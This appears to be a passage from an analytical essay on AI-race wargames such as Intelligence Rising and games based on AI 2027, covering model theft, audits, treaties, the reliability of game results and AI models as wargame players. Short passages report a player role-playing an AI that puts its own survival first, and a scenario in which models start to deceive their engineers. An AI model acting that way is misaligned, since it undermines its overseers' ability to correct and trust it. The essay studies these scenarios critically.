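The facilitators think the teams "blindsided" by late thefts had failed to secure their systems, so the natural advice is to improve security before the secrets become valuable. This applies fairly well to real companies, which also can't take back a copied model. Real security also takes longer to build, because a company may have to rebuild its computer systems, vet its staff and change how its researchers work, while a team in the game can strengthen its defences with one action.

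The games don't show that early security would have saved these teams, because the facilitators don't report what happened to teams that did invest in it. Some of those teams may have kept their secrets but lost the race because they had put less into research, and nobody would remember such a game as a lesson about theft.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a team has a 50% chance of reaching RTAI first, and that a rival will then try to steal the technology. The theft works 60% of the time against weak defences and 30% of the time against strong ones. With weak defences, the team has a 20% chance of getting there first and keeping its secrets (0.5 × 0.4). Strong defences are worth having unless they cut its chance of getting there first from 50% to below about 29%, since 0.29 × 0.7 is also about 20%. The team can therefore accept quite a large delay to its research for the sake of strong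 defences.

But a company that only wants to be first, and doesn't mind others following soon after, gains nothing from the extra security, which is an argument for governments to require it.

Governments in the game seldom thought that far ahead. In the first couple of turns, players tended to worry about data privacy, disinformation and biased algorithms, especially in games played before ChatGPT came out. Some government players were still working on misinformation while companies were already pursuing RTAI.

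### The "Sputnik moment"

Gruetzemacher and colleagues write that no cyberattack has yet shocked the world as Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, did when the Soviet Union launched it in 1957. That shock led the United States to spend heavily on science and space. The Americans had time to recover, and they landed on the Moon 12 years later. If a cyberattack causes a similar shock too late in an AI race, the researchers argue, the loser will probably have no chance to catch up.

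The facilitators suggest that Stuxnet may be the most impressive cyberattack by a state so far, but consider it very modest compared with the attack they have in mind. They compare that attack to Nazi Germany attacking the United States in 1944 and taking control of Oak Ridge and Los Alamos, two centres of the atomic bomb project. Germany couldn't have done that, but a modern attacker would only need to reach information, and the facilitators consider an equivalent attack plausible and arguably likely.

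The comparison exaggerates what a theft does. If Germany had captured Los Alamos, the Americans would have lost the laboratory, but a hacker who copies a model leaves the original in place. A closer parallel is the spying of Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos who gave the Soviet Union details of the bomb's design. The United States kept its bombs and its scientists, and the Soviets still had to build reactors to make plutonium before their first test in 1949. The victim of an AI theft likewise keeps its technology, though it loses its lead. It falls behind only if the attacker also sabotages its systems or uses the stolen model to pull ahead.

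The argument also depends on how much time is left. A team that loses its secrets on the final turn of a game has no chance to respond. A real race has no fixed end, but it could still move too quickly for a government to respond. The designers made AI progress faster in the game than they expected in reality so that players would take rapid change seriously. They later found that the faster pace had been surprisingly accurate, so it's hard to dismiss their worry about time as a product of the rules.

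The shock might also come earlier, from an attack on something other than an AI company. In an essay on Astral Codex Ten, a co-author of *AI 2027* expects AI-enabled hacking to scare people before AI-enabled bioterrorism does, partly because AI systems are getting better at writing code so quickly. That could warn governments while they still have time to act. But if the attack hit hospitals or power stations, governments might protect only those and not AI companies.

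The theft of a model would make a poor warning in any case, because the company may never find out that someone has copied it. By contrast, anyone with a suitable radio could pick up Sputnik's signal.

### Could a theft start a war?

The facilitators call a serious security failure "one of the most likely catalysts" of conventional or nuclear war late in an AI race. They saw blocs turn to hacking and fighting after a late theft, but they haven't linked any of the nuclear conflicts in their games to such a theft.

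Ranking theft among the most likely causes of war would require comparing it with the others, and the games had many. In the Paris session that TIME attended, a ban on chip exports, not theft, brought two nuclear powers to the brink of a showdown about an hour into play.

The claim is also hard to reconcile with the facilitators' explanation that states attack because they fear coming second. A successful theft removes that fear for the thief. If the victim started the war instead, it would first have to discover the theft, identify the thief and decide that fighting was better than sharing the lead.

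American officials identified Fuchs only around the time of the first Soviet test, and the two countries didn't go to war over his spying. That is a single case involving a different technology. A state that expected RTAI to give its rival permanent control of the world might take risks that no state took in response to the bomb.

The facilitators make an exception for an international project to build safe RTAI, like the International Space Station or the Large Hadron Collider. If the main rivals built the system together, they would not need to steal from each other or fear coming second.

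Neither example closely resembles a joint AI project, though. Physicists at the collider publish their results, so they have few secrets to protect, and China is not a partner in the space station. A joint AI project would give people from rival countries access to the same secrets, and one member could take them home and carry on alone. The games offer little reassurance about this, because teams rarely agreed to develop RTAI jointly and often broke the agreements they made.

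### Audit the companies near the finish

Gruetzemacher and colleagues base their case for audits on how companies behaved late in the game. Company players had talked a great deal about safety, then neglected it as they approached RTAI, while other teams rarely made audits a priority. The researchers also want companies to disclose more of their work, at least to government officials, because AI research has become much more secretive. They think governments need technical staff who can judge that work without relying on company lobbyists, and they consider the creation of AI safety institutes a promising step.

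No team chose to delay deploying RTAI, which is a good reason not to let companies be the only judges of their own safety. It is unclear whether audits would have changed this, because so few teams tried them.

The optional defection check can't settle the question either, because the designers assumed that verification makes cheating harder when they wrote the rule.

Players may have skipped audits partly because their actions were limited. A team gets two actions for two years of game time and may prefer to use them to improve its scores. A real government can inspect AI companies and do hundreds of other things in the same period.

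However, real audits add a security risk that the game leaves out. A rival could bribe an auditor who can examine an unreleased model, or hack the auditor's computer. If the aim is to prevent theft, someone also has to check the auditors' security.

### Promise to leave the losers independent

A state in second place may see its rival's RTAI as a threat to its existence. The facilitators therefore want rivals to agree in advance that whoever wins will leave the others' governments and values alone. They now consider such agreements "often a necessary condition" for the best outcomes.

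This would be hard for both sides, because democratic and authoritarian governments would have to accept each other's survival indefinitely. The facilitators live in Britain and the United States and are committed to Western values, but running the games made them more willing to accept a Chinese victory if Western states keep their independence. They consider that outcome far better than a global catastrophe.

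Gruetzemacher and colleagues recognise that such a promise would be hard to enforce. In their example, China agrees that Western states may still build their own RTAI if China develops it first, but by then China might be too powerful for anyone to hold it to the agreement. The facilitators propose building limits into the AI systems themselves and letting outsiders verify them, which would require unprecedented cooperation on each country's most sensitive technology. Inspectors who learned enough to check a system might also learn how to copy it, so a treaty meant to reduce the motive for theft could create new opportunities for theft.

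The parties would also have to agree on what independence means. A Western state without its own RTAI might have to use a Chinese system that follows Chinese rules on censorship and monitoring citizens. The facilitators also doubt that Russia would accept a treaty requiring it to give up annexing other countries' territory, and they mention Taiwan and the two Koreas as similar territorial disputes.

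The attacks by runners-up in the games show how dangerous it can be to have no agreement. They're weaker evidence that an agreement would prevent an attack, because states that sign one probably already trust each other more. A state that doubts its rival's promise also has a reason to steal the rival's model, since having a copy would make it less dependent on the rival's goodwill if the rival won.

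### What do players learn about security?

The facilitators believe that players leave with a better sense of how much cybersecurity and computing power matter, which they think people often underestimate in discussions of AI. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that this is an impression formed from talking to players during and just after games. Someone who has just lost a game to a hacker will naturally say that security is important, but may think about it much less a month later. Even a lasting change of mind would show only that the game is persuasive, which doesn't make its lessons accurate.

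The team promised a more rigorous evaluation based on surveys and interviews. In the 2024 preprint, Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite this evaluation as forthcoming work by Lara Mani and others, but no published version appears to exist. Mani also helped develop or run the game, so the evaluation would not be fully independent.

Theft doesn't hurt every player equally in these games, so researchers could test whether being robbed changes players' views on AI security. They could ask players about the subject before a game and again several months later. If those who had lost their secrets changed their views more than the others, the experience of being robbed would probably be the reason.

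### Why did other players learn something else?

Press coverage of Intelligence Rising has emphasised a different lesson. Axios presented the project mainly as support for the fear that runaway competition will lead people to recklessly adopt unsafe technology. Theft features even less in the lessons players took from the AI Futures Project's games.

The person who played OpenAI in a game at a November 2024 conference was struck by how strongly people were drawn to trust the AIs. The AIs only had to seem helpful and well-intentioned, without manipulating anyone, because anyone who refused to hand decisions to them expected to lose to someone who did. The player thought only an agreement among all the competitors could remove this pressure.

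That game ended well because a dice roll had given the AIs unusually good values. The players agreed to a pause near the end, but it was too loose to work, and the player thought that AIs with bad values would have prevented a stricter one. The same player concluded that people should take as much care not to ruin a situation that is going well as to rescue one that is going badly. The player also thought the outcome depended heavily on when the AIs gained certain abilities, such as superhuman persuasion.

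In *a crisis simulation changed how i think about ai risk*, Adler recounts playing an AI that put its own survival first, and describes what it is like to try to succeed as a misaligned AI, one whose values differ from those its makers wanted. Which country owns such an AI may matter less to it than whether anyone can stop it.

The scenario behind these games includes theft. The Star's *This AI forecast predicts storms ahead* (2025) describes *AI 2027* as a scenario in which AI systems are becoming smarter than humans and wreaking havoc on the global order. Chinese spies have stolen American AI secrets, the White House is rushing to retaliate, and engineers discover that their models are starting to deceive them.

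The most likely explanation for the difference is that nobody plays the AI in Intelligence Rising, while someone does in the AI Futures Project's games. In Intelligence Rising, the facilitator checks whether a team's RTAI is safe only when the team deploys it. Until then, the team's opponents are other people, and stealing from them is one of the best ways to get ahead. In the AI Futures Project's games, the AI is a participant from the start, so the other players spend much of their time deciding whether to trust it.

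The rules also differ in how much they draw attention to theft. Every team in Intelligence Rising has a score for cyber power, so players are constantly reminded that they can hack. The AI Futures Project assumes that a thief with too few chips will struggle to overtake the owner, so a theft is less likely to decide the game. The facilitators who drew the lessons about theft also see every secret move, unlike the players who gave these other accounts.

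A theft could still add to the pressure the player at the conference described. If China has a copy of an American model and relies on it for important decisions, American leaders have more reason to rely on the original, even if they doubt it is safe.

The AI Futures Project proposed in July 2026 to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The proposal isn't presented as a result of the group's games, but theft would matter to it, because a country that slows down may lose its lead if a rival can still steal its models and doesn't slow down too.

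## How far can results from these games be trusted?

The published results are good evidence of what can happen in an AI race played under these rules, but much weaker evidence of how often it would happen in a real one. This is partly because most of the evidence comes from Intelligence Rising, which is mainly a teaching game. *Open-Ended Wargames with Large Language Models* (2024) describes a common distinction between analytical games, which researchers use to study how changes in a situation or strategy affect the result, and educational games, which train players to make decisions. Since Intelligence Rising is mainly educational, its designers had little reason to hold the rules fixed and change one thing at a time, as an experimenter would.

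### The facilitators studied their own game

Avin, Fox and Gruetzemacher helped design Intelligence Rising, ran the games, decided what players' actions achieved and wrote the study. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge that facilitators in this position push the story in particular directions, sometimes without meaning to. The three are also similar in age, gender and academic affiliation, and they recruit new facilitators through their professional networks.

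The three facilitators share their experiences, which could make a pattern look stronger than it is. If one describes a dramatic late theft, the others may be more willing to let a similar attempt succeed in their own games. All three would then remember late thefts as common, partly because they had learned from one another to expect them.

The designers also built some of the results into the game. They set it up so that companies race ahead unless governments regulate or plan early, and governments fell behind in most games. No rule requires anyone to steal, but the designers gave every team a score for hacking.

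The best reply is that facilitators don't choose the players' moves. A facilitator who expects theft can let a hack succeed, but a player has to decide to hack first. The claim that players often try to steal is therefore more trustworthy than the claim that late thefts often decide games. This reply gets weaker as a game goes on, because a team whose first hack works will probably try another.

Facilitators' financial incentives are a smaller concern. Roughly half the games were free, and facilitators often waived their fee for the rest. When they were paid, the fee was fixed, so nobody earned more because a theft succeeded, although an exciting game might bring in more clients.

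The facilitators would like other teams to develop and run their own games so that everyone can compare results. If players also stole often in games run by people unconnected to Intelligence Rising, the bias of three facilitators couldn't explain the frequent theft.

### Who plays, and who plays China?

Of the 43 games, 21 took place in Britain, seven in the United States, six in continental Europe and one in Singapore, and eight were fully online. The players tended to be young, well educated and affluent, and many were already interested in AI risk. Such players have often read warnings that China will steal American models, so when they play China, they may steal because they think China does.

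Many players were also less comfortable playing China or a Chinese company than a Western country or company. Gruetzemacher and colleagues point out that a confident portrayal isn't necessarily accurate. Even Americans found it hard to switch between playing presidents of different parties. But someone who has little idea how a Chinese official thinks is likely to fall back on a familiar story about China.

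Many of the players knew the subject well. In at least 10 games, more than half the players worked in AI development or governance, and in another 15, more than half were training to. Real AI companies hire from much the same group, so these players are probably better stand-ins for company staff than for Chinese leaders. The Chinese team also wasn't the only one that stole, since the facilitators' examples include an American hack of Tencent. None of this shows whether Chinese players would steal more or less often. Organisers could find out by running some games with Chinese researchers or former officials on the Chinese team.

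Some important companies are missing too. The game has teams for large companies such as Alphabet and Microsoft, but the facilitators concede that small start-ups have led the development of the most innovative AI. A start-up could be an easier target because it has had less time to build its security. When the facilitators tried extra teams in the early free-form games, they found that teams without advanced AI research or the power to regulate it had few useful moves and rarely changed the outcome. That is a good reason to leave out campaigners or smaller countries, but not a start-up with one of the world's best models.

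### Players come to act

*Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) argues that games give players a strong bias towards action that real decision-makers don't have. League and Dawson both work at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory. In Intelligence Rising, a team that doesn't use its actions gives its rivals an advantage. A real government can wait for months, and its lawyers or diplomats may talk it out of an operation.

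Players also seldom face lasting consequences for being caught, because the game is over in an afternoon and the next one starts afresh. Suppose a game has six rounds and a successful theft is worth 2 points. The thief has a 50% chance of being caught, and if it is, rivals take 1 point from it in every remaining round. A thief in the first round would lose an average of 2.5 points to punishment, so the theft isn't worth it. In the second round, the expected loss equals the gain. From the third round on, the gain is larger, and in the last round nobody has time to punish the theft. The game's ending would therefore lead even cautious players to steal more in the later rounds.

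Deadlines seem to change how AI models play as well. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had three models play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 simulated crises. Claude Sonnet 4 won all its games without a deadline but 33% of those with one, while GPT-5.2's win rate rose from 0% to 75% with a deadline. The scenarios differed in other ways too, so the deadline may not explain the whole reversal.

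A real AI race could have something like a last round. A government that expects RTAI to give its owner permanent control of the world has little reason to fear punishment for stealing it, because nobody could punish the government if it won, and punishment would matter little compared with losing. This makes late thefts in the games more believable, but not early ones, since a real state caught stealing early might face years of sanctions and tighter security.

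### What can a game show without giving the odds?

A game can reveal options and chains of events that its players hadn't considered, and one occurrence may be enough to learn from. If two allies pool their defences and still lose their research, a company that was counting on late help from its government has learned of a weakness in its plan. The company can prepare for such a loss without knowing whether it happens in 5% of games or 50%.

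Companies use scenario planning in the same way, to prepare for events that are plausible but not necessarily likely. Gruetzemacher and colleagues cite the oil company Shell, which used scenarios to get through the 1973 oil crisis much better than its competitors.

Something that happens in a game isn't always possible in reality, because the facilitator may have been too generous. It helps to check each step separately. For a late theft to cause a disaster, the thief has to get in, copy the right files, have enough chips to run the model, and deploy it without making it safe. If each step has a 50% chance of happening once the previous ones have, the chance of all four is about 6%. Players who have just watched all four happen may think the sequence is much more likely.

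This defence is stronger when games are used to make plans than when they are used to set priorities. A company can use a game to find a gap in its security, but to decide whether to spend its next million dollars on closing that gap or on safety research, it needs at least a rough idea of how likely the gap is to be exploited.

### The loop between the games and *AI 2027*

Games based on *AI 2027* add less evidence about theft than they seem to. Kokotajlo and colleagues drew on early exercises to write the story, in which China steals a model called Agent-2. Later games, such as Contrary Sim, build on that story, so a player who steals a model as China may only be following it.

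The early exercises, the story and a later game should count as one piece of evidence, because the story and the later game add nothing new. Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that China would steal a model, and the results of the early exercises are three times as likely if it would as if it wouldn't. Those results should raise the reader's confidence to 75%. If the reader then counts the story and the later game as separate evidence of the same strength, that confidence wrongly rises to 96%.

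The number of thefts in the story was partly the writers' choice. In an online discussion after publication, one of them said it had been a toss-up whether China would also steal Agent-3 or Agent-4. They decided against it mainly because OpenBrain and the US government could quickly make a second theft harder and slower. China was also only two to three months behind through 2027, so it had less to gain. The same writer was unsure about sabotage, which the story assumes roughly cancels out between the US and China. The story could have gone quite differently if attacking were easier than defending.

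Someone who commented on the story before publication thought China would probably have stolen again. In the story, OpenBrain protects Agent-3 by closing many of its fast internet connections, so that copying the huge file would take more than three months. The commenter expected companies to train smaller models and get better at compressing them, which would shorten the copying time. Another reader pointed out that China might not need the file, because it could train its own model on the answers that OpenBrain's model gives.

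A game that starts from the published story inherits these choices. If the writers had settled the toss-up the other way, players might start with a stronger China and think of repeated theft as normal.

Kokotajlo and colleagues acknowledge this uncertainty. They call the story one of many possible futures and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. They also made the story specific enough for people to check against events, which is hard with a vague warning about theft.

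Intelligence Rising provides more independent evidence, because all 43 games took place before *AI 2027* came out. The two still overlap. For example, both groups refer to RAND's work on protecting model weights, and both draw on people who worry about AI risk. Any agreement between them about theft is stronger evidence than agreement between *AI 2027* and a game based on it, but weaker than agreement between unrelated sources.

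### Can AI players supply the missing numbers?

AI models can play a game far more often than people can. League and Dawson expect hundreds of runs in hours, compared with dozens over months for human players. AI players could also take roles that are hard to fill. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* notes the difficulty of getting Chinese or Russian citizens with government connections to play at a Washington think tank.

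Nobody has published a count of thefts by human players. Games with AI players could quickly produce a count of their own, but repeating a game doesn't remove the model's bias. League and Dawson compare this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Ankit Panda and Andrew Reddie argue in War on the Rocks that games with AI players provide data about language models, not about the human behaviour behind conflicts.

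A model may also repeat history instead of responding to the game. League and Dawson ran a set of Napoleonic wargames in which the model playing France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever had happened before. A model trained on text about *AI 2027* might likewise have China steal a model whenever it recognises the scenario. The story and the games would then continue to influence each other even if no human player had read the story.

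*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024), an early study, compared how national security experts and GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o responded to the same crisis near Taiwan. The current version of the paper covers 214 experts in 48 teams, up from 107 experts in an earlier version. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of the 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did. For GPT-4 the number was 10, and for GPT-4o it was 9. The discussions that the models wrote for their imaginary teams had a "farcical harmony". Describing the team members as pacifists rather than aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference.

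GPT-4 and GPT-4o also chose intelligence gathering and cyber operations more often than GPT-3.5. Lamparth and colleagues didn't measure the theft of AI technology, but the number of thefts by AI players might likewise depend on the model, even under the same rules. All three models are now long out of date, so their scores are mainly of historical interest.

More recent work hasn't measured theft either. *Shall We Play a Game?* (Matlin, Mahajan and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 studies of AI in wargames. It sorted games by how much freedom the players and the adjudicator have, not by what the players do, so it gives no rate of theft. The review found few attempts to automate games in which players can try anything and the adjudicator can decide anything. Intelligence Rising is close to this type, so researchers who wanted AI models to play it would have few earlier studies to build on.

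In November 2025, George Mason University's National Security Institute ran a game in which ChatGPT 4.0 played Russia against 15 military representatives of NATO countries in a crisis over a drilling platform near Svalbard (Wolfe, 2026, *Playing the Adversary*). The AI combined military, diplomatic and economic moves into coherent plans and gave the human players difficult choices. But experts on Russia found it too rational, and its plans ran without the delays, corruption and poor communication of a real government.

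Some of this came from the instructions, which included a penalty for escalation and so rewarded caution. The organisers had also given weight to two Russian intelligence services but left out the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service. Wolfe suggests that this may be why the AI made less use of aggressive, deniable operations than Russia would. Researchers using AI players to study espionage could make the same mistake by leaving out the agency that does most of the stealing. The exercise included covert moves, such as underwater drones that mapped weak points in cables, but nobody measured the theft of AI models.

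The simulation closest to an AI race couldn't have produced a theft, because players had no option to hack or steal. In *AGI Multi-Agent Alignment Simulation* (DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L, 2026), Claude, GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek's model each played the company that made it. Each player could take up to two actions per turn from a list of seven, which included buying computing power, lobbying and weakening a competitor's influence.

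The simulation does show how much the scoring affects play. Over dozens of three-year runs, the models concentrated on resources when these earned points, and competed less for computing power when good behaviour counted for more. DeepSeek's model also repeatedly became more open and democratic than its instructions required. DavidGhiberdic and Zoe L don't know why, and suspect this might change if players couldn't see everything their rivals did. An AI model playing a Chinese company may therefore be no better a guide to China than a British student in the same role.

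### An experiment to separate players from rules

A small test by League and Dawson shows how to study the effect of a game's rules. They gave AI players a border dispute between two nuclear powers and let each side choose its own goals. The players avoided war, even after one side received additional tactical nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson then told that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Each version had only a few runs, so the result is tentative. League and Dawson propose running one scenario a few hundred times with a single model, separately varying the players' goals and whether they choose moves from a menu.

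Researchers could study theft in the same way. Every team would get the same scenario, in which a rival is about two years ahead in AI. The organisers would vary three things at random.

| What varies | Easy setting | Hard setting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of attempting a theft | One of the team's two actions | Both actions |
| Chance that the victim detects it | 10% | 70% |
| Computing power needed to use a stolen model | None | Half the thief's supply |

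Two settings for each of three conditions make eight versions of the game. Each team would learn its own settings in private. The briefing would have to give the costs and risks of several moves, such as recruiting, lobbying and hacking, because covering only theft would suggest it to the players. Fixed odds would replace the facilitator's judgement. The organisers would record each team's choice before rolling any dice, so that luck couldn't affect the result.

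Suppose 80% of teams attempt a theft when all three settings are easy, and 20% when all three are hard. The rules would then explain most of the theft. If 70% still attempted it under the hard settings, players would seem strongly inclined to steal, at least in this scenario. Versions that mix easy and hard settings would show which condition matters most. Players might, for example, care a lot about detection and hardly at all about computing power.

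The experiment would need far more decisions than there have been games of Intelligence Rising. Researchers would need about 200 decisions to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop in attempted thefts from 60% to 40%. The same 200 could test all three conditions, because each condition would be set to easy for half the teams. With one decision per game, collecting them would take almost 18 years at the pace of the study's 43 games. Detecting a drop from 80% to 40% would take only about 45 decisions.

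A short decision game would be enough in place of a full game, and Gruetzemacher and colleagues note that this format loses little when people play online. If 40 people played in ten teams, each session would produce ten decisions, and 20 sessions would produce 200. Teams wouldn't see one another's choices, and each session would include several versions of the game so that an unusual group couldn't distort the comparison. The short format would show whether a team attempts a theft, but not what happens to the race afterwards.

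Researchers could make punishment matter more by having teams in some sessions return a week later and play on with the consequences, although the punishment would still be only a loss of points. If fewer teams stole in those sessions, theft is probably more frequent in one-afternoon games than it would be in reality.

AI models could play all eight versions first, to find unclear rules and settings that make no difference. Researchers should use models from several developers and change the names of countries and companies in the game, so that the models are less likely to repeat *AI 2027*. People should then play the same versions. Payne considers AI simulation useful only if researchers calibrate it against known patterns of human reasoning, and this experiment would provide some of the human results needed for that. If people stole less when detection was likely but the models didn't,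 researchers would learn little about deterring human thieves by running more AI games.
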